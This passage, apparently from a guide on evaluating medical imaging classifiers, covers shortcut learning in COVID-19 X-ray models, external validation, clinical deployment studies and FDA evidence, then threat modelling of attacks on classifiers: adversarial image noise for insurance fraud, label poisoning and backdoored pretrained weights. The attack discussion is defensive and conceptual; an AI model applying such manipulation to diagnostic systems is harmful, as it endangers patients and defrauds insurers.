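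In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network on masked images to separate COVID-19 from everything else, and tested it on a comparison collection left out of training. They also tried to keep all the X-rays uploaded by one doctor on the same side of the split. The AUC was 0.68 when the NIH images were left out, 0.62 when CheXpert was, and 0.36 when the children's X-rays were. An AUC well below 0.5 in a masked test is as much a warning as one well above it, and 0.36 is further from chance than 0.62. The network tended to score the children's X-rays as COVID-19 because they looked so unlike the other comparison images.

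These experiments showed that shortcuts were available in the data. Whether classifiers trained on complete X-rays relied on them was a separate question.

### What the COVID-19 networks had learned

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical classifier of the time to examine it. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a network pretrained on ImageNet, on 408 X-rays from the GitHub collection and 112,120 from the NIH. They trained a second version on two Spanish collections, with 1,596 X-rays from COVID-19 patients and 96,270 from other patients. They split the images by patient and tested each version on both datasets.

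Both versions had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset, but DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing.

The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts because both collections came from the same region and were published by the same team. But the ordinary X-rays came from one hospital and the COVID-19 ones from several, in different years. The beam had also passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 4.7% of the others. Hospitals often use this view for patients too ill to stand, so the view itself can indicate severe illness, regardless of how the lungs look.

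A fall in AUC could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested two of them. Large networks might be especially prone to learning shortcuts, so the team tried AlexNet and a simple classifier trained on the features of a frozen DenseNet. The fall was no smaller, so freezing the pretrained network does not protect against shortcuts. The GitHub images, many of them from journal figures, might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, so the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. AUC still fell.

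They then made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the network's output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image x with reference images x′, in this case X-rays without COVID-19 from the training set. It blends the two images in a random proportion α between 0 and 1, and measures how sensitive the output f is to each pixel i of the blend. The importance of pixel i is the average, over many references and proportions, of

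(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

The maps show a pixel as important if it differs from the reference images and changing it affects the output. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19.

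To check the maps, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative X-ray, the swap raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. In the positive X-ray, it lowered the probability only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the network still classified it as positive. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in another negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. These results come from individual X-rays, so they show that letters and posture could influence the network but not how often they changed a diagnosis.

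The team also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also frequently added or removed letters and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They infer this because half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and there is evidence that some of the rest could come from shortcuts common to both datasets. The drop is well supported, but nobody measured how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts, so the conclusion is plausible but unproven.

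Imaging Technology News reports that several hospitals deployed COVID-Net, one of the classifiers from this period, although it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave told the outlet that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors already had a laboratory test.

### A review of more than 2,000 papers

Roberts and colleagues looked for every paper or preprint from January to 3 October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. The table gives the number of papers left at each stage.

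| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Initial search | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| After reading titles and abstracts | 415 |
| After reading the full text for relevance | 319 |
| After checking the documentation | 61 |

The documentation check excluded 258 papers because readers could not have reproduced their methods. Papers on neural networks had to satisfy eight items of the CLAIM checklist, and 215 failed. Of these, 61% did not adequately explain how the final model was chosen, 58% how the images were prepared and 49% how the network was trained. Papers using older machine-learning methods had to identify their data and score at least 6 out of 36 on a separate quality score, and 44 failed.

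The reviewers then assessed the risk of bias in the remaining 61 papers. They rated 54 as high risk in at least one of four areas, and the other seven as unclear in at least one. The most common problem was the choice of patients, which put 45 papers at high risk. Some used public images whose diagnosis nobody could confirm, and others compared groups that differed in age. Only 13 papers reported external validation (a test on data from another source), and one of those accidentally tested its model on the training data.

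The reviewers found no model of potential clinical use. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* includes 62 papers instead of 61 and reaches the same conclusion. Their finding is strong evidence about the papers they studied in detail, but weaker evidence about the 258 they excluded, some of which may describe good models badly. Roberts and colleagues note that several high-quality papers from leading journals failed the documentation check.

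### Recognising the individual machine

Using the same scanner model at every hospital does not solve the problem. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four units of one commercial model and found that each left its own marks on the images. For example, one unit had broken sensors that caused streaks, and in another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

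The researchers corrected these faults as well as they could in images of patients from two of the units. A measure of how strongly the images depended on the unit, where 0 means not at all, fell from 0.440 to 0.189. The same measure of how strongly they depended on the patients' disease was only about 0.04 before and after the correction. Neural networks still identified the unit with an AUC of 1.0. When given only a patch of tissue 3 mm square, they had an AUC of 0.98 using all the laser's wavelengths and 0.74 using one.

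Bender and colleagues then trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, and varied how strongly the disease was associated with the unit. They measured the association with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the unit determines the label. In a balanced dataset with a phi of 0.5, 75% of the patients on one unit and 25% of those on the other are ill. Networks trained at a phi of 0.5 did well when the association in the test data was equally strong or stronger, but their AUC fell steadily as it weakened and then reversed. When the unit fully determined the label in training, the networks classified everyone on one unit as ill and everyone on the other as healthy.

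Networks trained on balanced data performed about equally well on both units, whatever the pattern in the test data. Correcting the images had not removed the marks, but after balancing, the marks no longer helped to predict the disease. This result strongly supports balancing the training data.

### Predicting the source

The simplest check needs only a table of how many ill and healthy patients came from each hospital, scanner and collection. From these counts a reviewer can calculate the accuracy or AUC of a program that predicts illness from the source alone, as in the two-hospital example above. On Narin's dataset, such a program would be 100% accurate. If every source has the same share of ill patients, the source alone does not help predict illness and the AUC is 0.5.

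When the shares differ, the next step is to train a network to identify each image's source. The images should all have the same diagnosis, so that the network cannot use the disease, and the training and test sets should be split by patient. If all the ill patients came from one source, the ill and healthy groups cannot be compared this way, and the reviewer has to hide the anatomy first, as Maguolo and Nanni did. They recommend publishing such a source-recognition result beside every COVID-19 result that uses the GitHub collection.

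A high score is a warning, but it does not prove that the diagnostic classifier uses the source, since Bender's balanced networks did not use it. A low score can also mislead, because the reviewer may have had too few images to train the network, or the records may omit the important division, such as two scanners in one department. The test also does not find ink, drains or other shortcuts that occur within each source.

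### Hiding the anatomy

A reviewer can hide the diseased organ in each image, then either train a new network on the masked images or run the finished classifier on them. Training a new network shows whether the rest of the image predicts the label. Running the finished classifier tests whether it depends on the rest of the image, but its outputs may be erratic because images with a black square are unlike anything in its training set. The results from a new network are usually easier to interpret, and a reviewer who has the images can train one without access to the developer's classifier.

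The mask should have the same size and shape in every image. A mask that follows the outline of the lungs would reveal their size, which gives some indication of the patient's age. A result near chance is only partly reassuring, because the mask also hides any shortcut in the middle of the image, such as a chest drain or a difference in contrast. Maguolo and Nanni therefore describe their figures as a minimum for how well a classifier could recognise the source.

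Some developers remove everything except the lungs from the images before training. This takes away letters and borders but leaves the scanner's contrast and noise. Bassi and Attux studied this approach in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* and found that the results still depended on the source of the images.

### Comparing patients from the same source

The most direct remedy is to take ill and healthy patients from the same hospitals, scanners and years. Reported accuracy is then often lower and more believable. Castiglioni and colleagues, whose work Maguolo and Nanni describe, trained networks on 250 COVID-19 and 250 healthy X-rays from their own private dataset. They reported an AUC of 0.80 on 110 other patients, well below most results from merged public collections.

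When the developer can't collect new images, a reviewer can calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each source. A classifier that relies on the scanner tends to have high sensitivity and low specificity on images from one machine and the reverse on another, as Bender's biased networks did. With few patients per scanner, the reviewer can detect only gross failures this way. If a source supplied only ill or only healthy patients, one of the two figures can't be calculated for it, and the reported accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier recognises disease.

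Matching by source leaves other differences between the groups. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, identified the patient's sex as a shortcut in photoacoustic images. Matching by source would not remove this shortcut if a hospital's ill patients were mostly men and its healthy volunteers mostly women. Age, the view of the X-ray and the severity of illness can cause similar problems. A developer can match only for what the records contain, and each extra criterion leaves fewer usable images.

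Roberts and colleagues also suggest running COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays from before the pandemic, where every positive result must be wrong. The same test works for any new disease. The old X-rays should come from a source the developer did not use, because otherwise the classifier may label them negative because it recognises the collection.

### Searching for duplicates

Merged public datasets need to be checked for duplicate images, even when each source dataset was split properly. Anyone could upload images to several of the COVID-19 collections, so the same X-ray could appear in more than one. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from others and released under a new name. One such dataset combined several collections, and its makers did not notice that one of those collections already contained another.

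A reviewer should trace each part of a dataset to its original source and then compare the images themselves, using the strict pixel comparison described in the previous section. This comparison can miss copies that have been cropped, marked with arrows or heavily compressed, and it will not find different X-rays of the same patient. It also does not detect shortcuts. Kermany's X-rays of children passed it, yet they were among the worst possible comparison images for adults with COVID-19.

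### Using saliency maps and edited images

Developers often present saliency maps as evidence that a classifier relies on the relevant part of the body. If a map highlights a letter or the border of an image, there is good reason to suspect a problem. A map that highlights the lungs is much weaker evidence that the classifier recognises disease, because it shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there. In Bassi and Attux's study, the highlighted areas matched those that radiologists consider important, but the classifier still depended on the source of the images.

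Bender's results show that these maps can help reveal a shortcut. As the link between unit and disease grew stronger, the highlighted areas moved from the tissue to places where noise from the machine was most visible. But a network could also recognise the unit from a tiny patch of tissue, so a map that highlighted only tissue would not have ruled out a shortcut. Each map also covers only one image, and a paper may print only the most convincing ones.

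Editing the images is a better way to test a particular suspicion. The reviewer can remove the ink, swap the letters or paste in a drain, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Any edit may affect the classifier's output, so the reviewer should also make random edits of the same size for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did. This test covers only the features that someone thinks to edit.

Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the view of the X-ray, and both kinds worked well on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. If COVID-19 patients at both the training hospital and the new one are more often men, or more often X-rayed from the front, a classifier can use sex or view at both hospitals and appear to recognise the disease.

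## Testing the classifier at other hospitals and in clinics

The checks so far use images that a developer or reviewer already has. They can expose an unfair test or a shortcut, but they don't measure how well a classifier will work on another hospital's patients or when busy nurses have to use it. DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 networks that looked almost perfect on one dataset did worse on a second.

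### Four stages of testing

Testing can go through four stages, each closer to real use and more expensive than the one before.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | The developer tests on images set aside from the original dataset | Whether the classifier works on new patients from the same source |
| External validation | Researchers test on stored images from an institution that supplied no training data | Whether it works with other scanners and other patients |
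| Silent running | The classifier analyses each new patient's images as they arrive, but staff do not see its answers | How it copes with unselected images, including bad ones, and with the hospital's computers |
| Prospective trial | Staff see the answers and act on them while researchers follow the patients | How it changes decisions, waiting times and health |

Silent running is safe for patients because nobody acts on the output. But someone still has to establish the correct diagnoses, and patients whom the doctors cleared may have no further tests for months. Without follow-up, if the doctor and the classifier both miss a disease, the classifier's answer is counted as correct.

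If a prospective trial uses the classifier for every patient, researchers can measure its accuracy in live use but have no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. A randomised trial provides that group by assigning patients by chance to care with or without the classifier.

### How much accuracy falls at other hospitals

*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) combined 44 studies of programs that find broken bones on CT scans. Average sensitivity was 94% on test images from the developers' own team or hospital and 85% on images from elsewhere, so the share of missed fractures rose from 6% to 15%. Specificity was similar, at 91% and 92%. Commercial products had sensitivities of 68% to 80%.

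The review's two averages come largely from different programs in different studies, so harder cases in the external studies could explain part of the gap. The confidence intervals for sensitivity also overlap (88% to 97% and 77% to 91%), and the reviewers did not test the difference statistically.

An older review avoids this problem by comparing each algorithm's external result with its own internal one. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 83 studies with 86 algorithms. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. The loss was at least 0.05 for 42 of them (49%), on a scale from 0 to 1, and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). A loss of 0.10 would take an AUC from 0.95 to 0.85. About 46% of the algorithms changed little in either direction, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

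Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with the size of the loss, so a reader cannot predict the loss from a paper and needs to see an external test. The true losses may be larger than the published ones, because developers whose classifiers failed elsewhere have little reason to publish. Yu and colleagues advise caution when an external result is higher than the internal one, because leakage or an unrepresentative dataset could be the reason.

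Other reviews show how much the loss varies. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 studies with a median of 460 patients, found that performance fell by 6% on average among the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence* found no loss for torn knee cartilage. Sensitivity was 82% in external tests and 81% in internal ones, and specificity was ten percentage points higher externally. However, the external figures came from only four studies, which tested different algorithms from most of the internal studies.

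Classifiers trained on few images from one place especially need testing elsewhere. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (2025) tested a classifier that diagnoses an inherited muscle disease from microscope images of skin cells and was developed with images from a single institution. Its accuracy fell considerably, to 74%, on images from outside that institution, taken with different microscopes and settings. Many developers never run such a test. Of the 15 studies of skin cancer classifiers in *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy*, one had an external test set.

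### Google's retinal screening system in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, can cause blindness if it is not treated in time. Under the national screening programme, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist, who could take weeks to reply. Google had a neural network that could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

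Its researchers first tested the network on 25,326 stored photographs from the Thai programme, in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). The network's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 97% and its specificity was 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders. This external validation included only gradable photographs, meaning those clear enough to diagnose, so it could not measure how often the network would have to reject a picture.

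Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Google had designed it to reject blurred or dark pictures because a guess could miss disease. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken enough to widen patients' pupils, which lets the camera capture more of the retina. Nurses also had many patients to photograph and little time for each.

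Probably more than 21% of patients were affected, since one unusable picture leaves an examination incomplete. If each patient had one picture taken per eye and refusals in the two eyes were unrelated, 38% of patients would have had at least one picture refused. Poor lighting tends to spoil both pictures, so the real share was probably between 21% and 38%.

When the system refused a photograph, patients were told to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital, which could mean missing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought the photograph showed a healthy eye and the journey was unnecessary. They spent time retaking photographs, and some discouraged patients from joining the study to spare them the trip. The system also needed an internet connection to upload each photograph. During one screening session the connection failed for two hours, and the clinic screened about 100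 patients instead of 200.

This shows that accuracy on gradable images leaves out a large part of what patients experience, not that the network diagnosed badly. Suppose a system refuses 21 of 100 images and grades 95% of the rest correctly. It gives a correct answer for about 75 images, and someone else has to deal with the 21 it refused. A less strict system would grade more poor images but probably make more mistakes. Silent running would have revealed the refusals and slow connections before any patient had to travel, but not how nurses and patients would react.

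The later prospective study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported more encouraging diagnostic results. It analysed 7,651 patients screened at Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The network gave its recommendation immediately, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the network's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with disease.

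The network's accuracy therefore held up well in live use. It is less clear whether patients were better off, because the study had no group screened without the network. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, considers the findings about delivering care more valuable than the accuracy figures. It leaves open questions such as whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend their referral.

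### A randomised trial of breast screening

Unlike the Thai study, the MASAI trial in Sweden had a comparison group. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, a commercial AI system first rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

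The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The study counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that earlier results showed 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% less reading work for radiologists with AI support.

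ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and it did. The gain in sensitivity is better supported, although some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms.

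The AI system was trained on over 200,000 scans, according to the news report *AI Mammography Detects 9% More Breast Cancers in Landmark Trial* (Intelligibberish, 2026), compared with 4,000 images for Kermany's limited model. The difference matters most for the rarer class, cancer. About eight in every 1,000 women in the AI-supported group had cancer, so 4,000 consecutive mammograms from such a programme would include only about 32 cancers. A developer can collect more images of cancers from hospital records, but a few hundred would still cover few combinations of tumour type, breast density and machine.

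A large training set does not guarantee success, as Google found in Thailand. The mammography trial tested one product in one country, with a radiologist reading every mammogram, so it provides no evidence that a classifier trained on a small dataset would do as well, or that the same product would be safe to use without a radiologist.

### Finding the cause of a loss

When a classifier does worse at a new hospital, the fix depends on the cause. Correcting a badly placed threshold takes an afternoon, but a classifier trained without images of early disease needs new training images that show it.

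If a classifier performs worse at a new hospital, the threshold is the easiest cause to check. For example, a new scanner might make every image slightly brighter, which raises every patient's score without changing their order. Sensitivity then rises and specificity falls, but the AUC stays the same because it depends only on the order. The hospital can choose a new threshold using some of its own cases and test it on others. If the AUC has also fallen, a new threshold will not restore the original performance.

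A classifier for broken neck bones had similar sensitivity in its internal test (85%) and on older injured patients elsewhere (86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*). A lower threshold is an unlikely explanation, because one that caused so many extra false alarms would normally also have caught noticeably more fractures. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans caused the false alarms. The study had only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

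A classifier's sensitivity can fall at a new site because more of the ill patients there have early disease, even if it detects each stage as well as before. Suppose it finds 98% of advanced cases and 80% of early ones. At a specialist hospital where 80% of the ill patients have advanced disease, its sensitivity is 94.4%. In a screening clinic where 30% do, it is 85.4%. This nine-point fall is as large as the one in the fracture review. To check whether the mix of stages explains such a gap, a reviewer calculates sensitivity for each stage at both sites, then averages the new site's figures using the old site's proportions of early and advanced cases. If the gap disappears, the mix of stages explains it. If sensitivity is lower within each stage, something else is reducing it.

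The same calculation works for age, sex and other recorded characteristics. In *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection*, Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that a product that did well overall performed differently depending on breast density and on whether a mammogram showed certain abnormalities, such as calcium deposits. Approved products may also do worse at centres where many women have had breast-conserving surgery, according to research reported in AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025).

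Grouping patients by many characteristics soon leaves groups too small to compare. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) instead uses a generative model trained on the development patients to score how similar each outside patient is to them. Researchers can then measure performance separately on similar and dissimilar patients. At every hospital in the study, prediction errors grew as patients became less similar, though more steeply at some than at others. Poor results only on dissimilar patients suggest a problem with the patient mix. If the classifier also fails on similar patients, the reviewer should check the equipment, the labels and whether the classifier relies on a shortcut.

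The best way to isolate the effect of the scanner is to image the same patients on two machines, but this is seldom practical, and with X-rays or CT it means extra radiation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes another way to test programs that detect small growths in the lungs. It alters existing CT scans in controlled steps to imitate different scanner settings and reruns the program after each change. Any drop in performance must come from the alteration, because the patients and diagnoses are identical. The simulated changes may still fail to reproduce some peculiarities of a real machine.

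A change of equipment can also affect how many images are usable. Community screening in poorer countries often uses handheld cameras, without drops to dilate patients' pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images under these conditions.

Apparent errors at a new hospital often have several causes at once. The hospital may have a different scanner, patients with milder disease, and radiologists who label borderline cases differently. The reviewer should therefore have experts relabel a sample of these cases before attributing the errors to the classifier.

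### How many outside cases to ask for

A reviewer can work out the number of cases from the precision needed. If p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin either way, the number of ill patients for a 95% confidence interval is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Measuring an expected sensitivity of 90% with a margin of five points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 ill patients. If the classifier finds 125 of them, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 94%. Measuring a specificity of about 90% with the same margin takes 139 healthy patients. A reasonable minimum is therefore 140 ill and 140 healthy patients, each a different person.

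Detecting a fall in sensitivity can take hundreds of ill patients. If the developer reports a sensitivity of 94%, a test needs roughly 105 ill patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a real fall to 85%, and about 300 for a fall to 89%. Both numbers treat the developer's figure as exact, and allowing for its uncertainty would raise them.

If the hospital tests consecutive patients, it needs about 1,400 to find 140 ill ones when 10% are ill, and about 14,000 when 1% are ill. Most external validations therefore include extra ill patients, which is acceptable for measuring sensitivity and specificity as long as the ill patients are typical.

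Published external tests are often very small. *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections* had an external group of 30 patients and reported accuracy per CT slice rather than per patient, which makes the test look larger than it was. Even if all 30 patients had had spinal infections and the algorithm had detected 27 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

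Testing a classifier on a thousand patients from one outside hospital gives a precise result for that hospital, but does not show how much results vary between hospitals. A reviewer should ask for separate results from several hospitals and have the classifier tested on local patients before use.

### What authorised devices have published

*Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 medical AI tools by July 2026, 1,164 of them for radiology. Manufacturers bring most of these tools to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which does not always require a new clinical study.

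*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 717 radiology devices. It found clinical testing for 208 (29%), testing with a human operator for 56 (8%), prospective testing for 33 (5%), and all three for six.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, give a higher figure, with a clinical performance study found for 505 (56%) of 903 devices from all specialties. The two teams covered different devices and categorised the testing differently. Even in this higher count, half of the 505 studies did not state their design, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. Only 183 reported sensitivity.

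Neither count shows how many devices had a proper external validation. The closest evidence is in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices. The public documents gave test site locations for 18.4% of them (median four sites) and the sample size for 46.7% (median 300). For most devices, an outsider cannot tell from these documents whether the test patients came from hospitals that had supplied training data. Some manufacturers may have run good tests without publishing the details.

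Trials that follow patients' health are rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found registered trials for three of 1,059 radiology devices. Across all specialties, three devices had a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The researchers searched for registered trials using links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that a summary did not mention. The true numbers are probably higher, but they would have to be many times higher for such trials to be common.

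Devices without published studies may also be recalled more often. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a recall rate of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. This is weak evidence that testing prevents recalls, because the devices differed in other ways. Devices that combined software with hardware had a much higher risk of recall, and the link with clinical studies became uncertain after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

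Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that buyers should ask for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and should find out whether the test patients resemble their own and who was excluded. Given what happened in Thailand, buyers should also ask how many images the system rejected without grading and what happened to the patients whose images were rejected.

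## Working out who could attack, where, and what regulators ask

A classifier's resistance to attack needs separate tests, because tests on the developer's own images and at other hospitals contain no attacks. Nobody can test every possible attack, and much of the research assumes attackers with more access than most real people would have. A reviewer can narrow down which attacks to test with a threat model, a written list of who might attack the classifier, what they want, what they can access and what they know.

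### Writing a threat model

A threat analysis starts with the attacker's goal, because that determines what counts as a successful attack. An attacker may want to cause a wrong diagnosis for one patient or for many, stop the classifier from working, or learn the names of people whose images were used to train it. A classifier that resists one of these attacks can still be defenceless against another.

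Access means what the attacker can read or change. A patient can usually influence only their own images. A technician may be able to alter any image before the classifier receives it, and a contractor who labels training images can change what the classifier learns. Some attackers can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs.

Attacks vary by how much the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, where the attacker has the model's weights, to black-box attacks, where they don't. Transfer learning creates cases in between. If a developer used Inception-v3 as a frozen feature extractor for the four retinal classes, anyone who knows that can download all but 8,196 of the classifier's roughly 23 million weights.

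It also helps to write down whether the attacker has to deceive a radiologist as well as the software. An altered image has to look normal if a radiologist also reads it, but not if software alone makes the decision.

Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier rates the mole as suspicious. The threat model might include a dermatologist who wants harmless moles rated as suspicious and can edit photographs before uploading them. The dermatologist knows which pretrained network the developer used but doesn't have the final weights, and an auditor sometimes looks at the photographs. A test for this attacker would use small alterations made on a surrogate model. If nobody looks at the photographs, the alterations need not be small, and limiting their size would make the test too easy to pass.

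Each entry should also name the simplest attack the same person could carry out with the same access. Someone who can edit the diagnosis in the patient's record has no reason to fool the classifier, so the hospital should focus on protecting the record.

### From the scanner to the diagnosis

Hospitals store images in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which receives them from scanners and sends them to doctors' workstations and any classifier. The table follows an image along this route and also covers the materials the developer used to build the classifier.

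| Point | Who might reach it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner or camera | Staff, service engineers, the patient | Put a mark in view or change the settings |
| Transfer to the archive | Anyone on the network, if images travel unencrypted | Alter or replace images on the way |
| Image archive | Staff, administrators, intruders with a stolen password | Alter, swap, delete or copy stored images |
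| Training set | Developers, labellers, contributors to public datasets | Add doctored images or change labels |
| Pretrained weights | Whoever publishes or hosts them | Plant a backdoor before the developer downloads them |
| Finished classifier | The supplier, server administrators | Copy or replace the weights, or move the threshold |
| Output | Users of the reporting software, anyone who can submit images | Change the diagnosis, or study the scores to learn about the training data |

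Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports a talk in which Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist, and other specialists said image data is also at risk in the ordering system, the workstation and the software for writing reports. Forghani also warned that USB drives and discs can carry malicious software into a hospital. Research has covered some of these access points better than others. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* found far fewer publications on the security of image archives than on healthcare computing in general, and many of the publications on archives dealt with sending images over public networks.

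The training set deserves more attention when it is small, because each corrupted label makes up a larger share of it. Radiology Business reports that Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* that a cyberattack could corrupt labels a developer later uses for training, and that the damage might become apparent only when someone tests the classifier. Forty false labels would affect 1% of the 4,000 images used to train Kermany's limited model, but only 0.04% of the 108,312 used to train the full one.

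### The argument that fraud supplies a motive

A threat model needs people with a reason to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019), first circulated in 2018, makes the best-known argument that medicine has many such people. The researchers fooled three medical classifiers of their own, but much of the paper is about financial motives for attacks.

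In the United States, what an insurer pays a hospital or doctor often depends on the patient's diagnosis code. Some providers choose codes that pay more than they should, which is called upcoding, and insurers spend millions of dollars to detect it. Insurers already require particular tests as proof of some diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues expect them to require confirmation from an algorithm too, in which case anyone who could secretly control the algorithm's output would also control the payment. The country spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011.

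The main example is a Florida dermatologist who received 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might try to prevent such fraud by having a classifier check each photograph before it pays for an operation. A dishonest dermatologist could then add invisible noise to photographs of borderline moles. A human auditor would have trouble proving fraud, because experts disagree about borderline moles.

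Drug trials offer a larger reward for cheating. Cancer drugs earned a median of $1.67 billion within about four years of approval, according to a study that the paper cites, and regulators accept some measurements from scans, such as tumour size, as evidence that a drug works. If software made those measurements, a company could alter the scans slightly to make its drug look more effective. Insurers could cheat as well. If the rules obliged an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic retinopathy, the insurer could save money by altering mildly positive images so that the classifier labelled them negative.

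Finlayson and colleagues give several more reasons why medicine would be an easy target. Scanners and cameras capture the body in standard positions, so an attacker does not have to allow for changes in lighting or angle, as an attacker of self-driving cars does. Most medical classifiers start from the same few pretrained networks, which makes it easier to prepare an attack on a copy. Hospitals also update their software slowly, so a weakness in a classifier could last for years. As late as 2013, most American hospitals used a system of disease codes published in 1978, although its successor had been available since 1990.

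Finlayson and other colleagues made a shorter version of the case in *Science* in 2019, with more emphasis on the software insurers use to process claims. They treated upcoding as an early form of the same behaviour, since a provider who searches for the best-paying combination of codes is already looking for inputs that an automated system handles badly.

### Why an insider might choose something simpler

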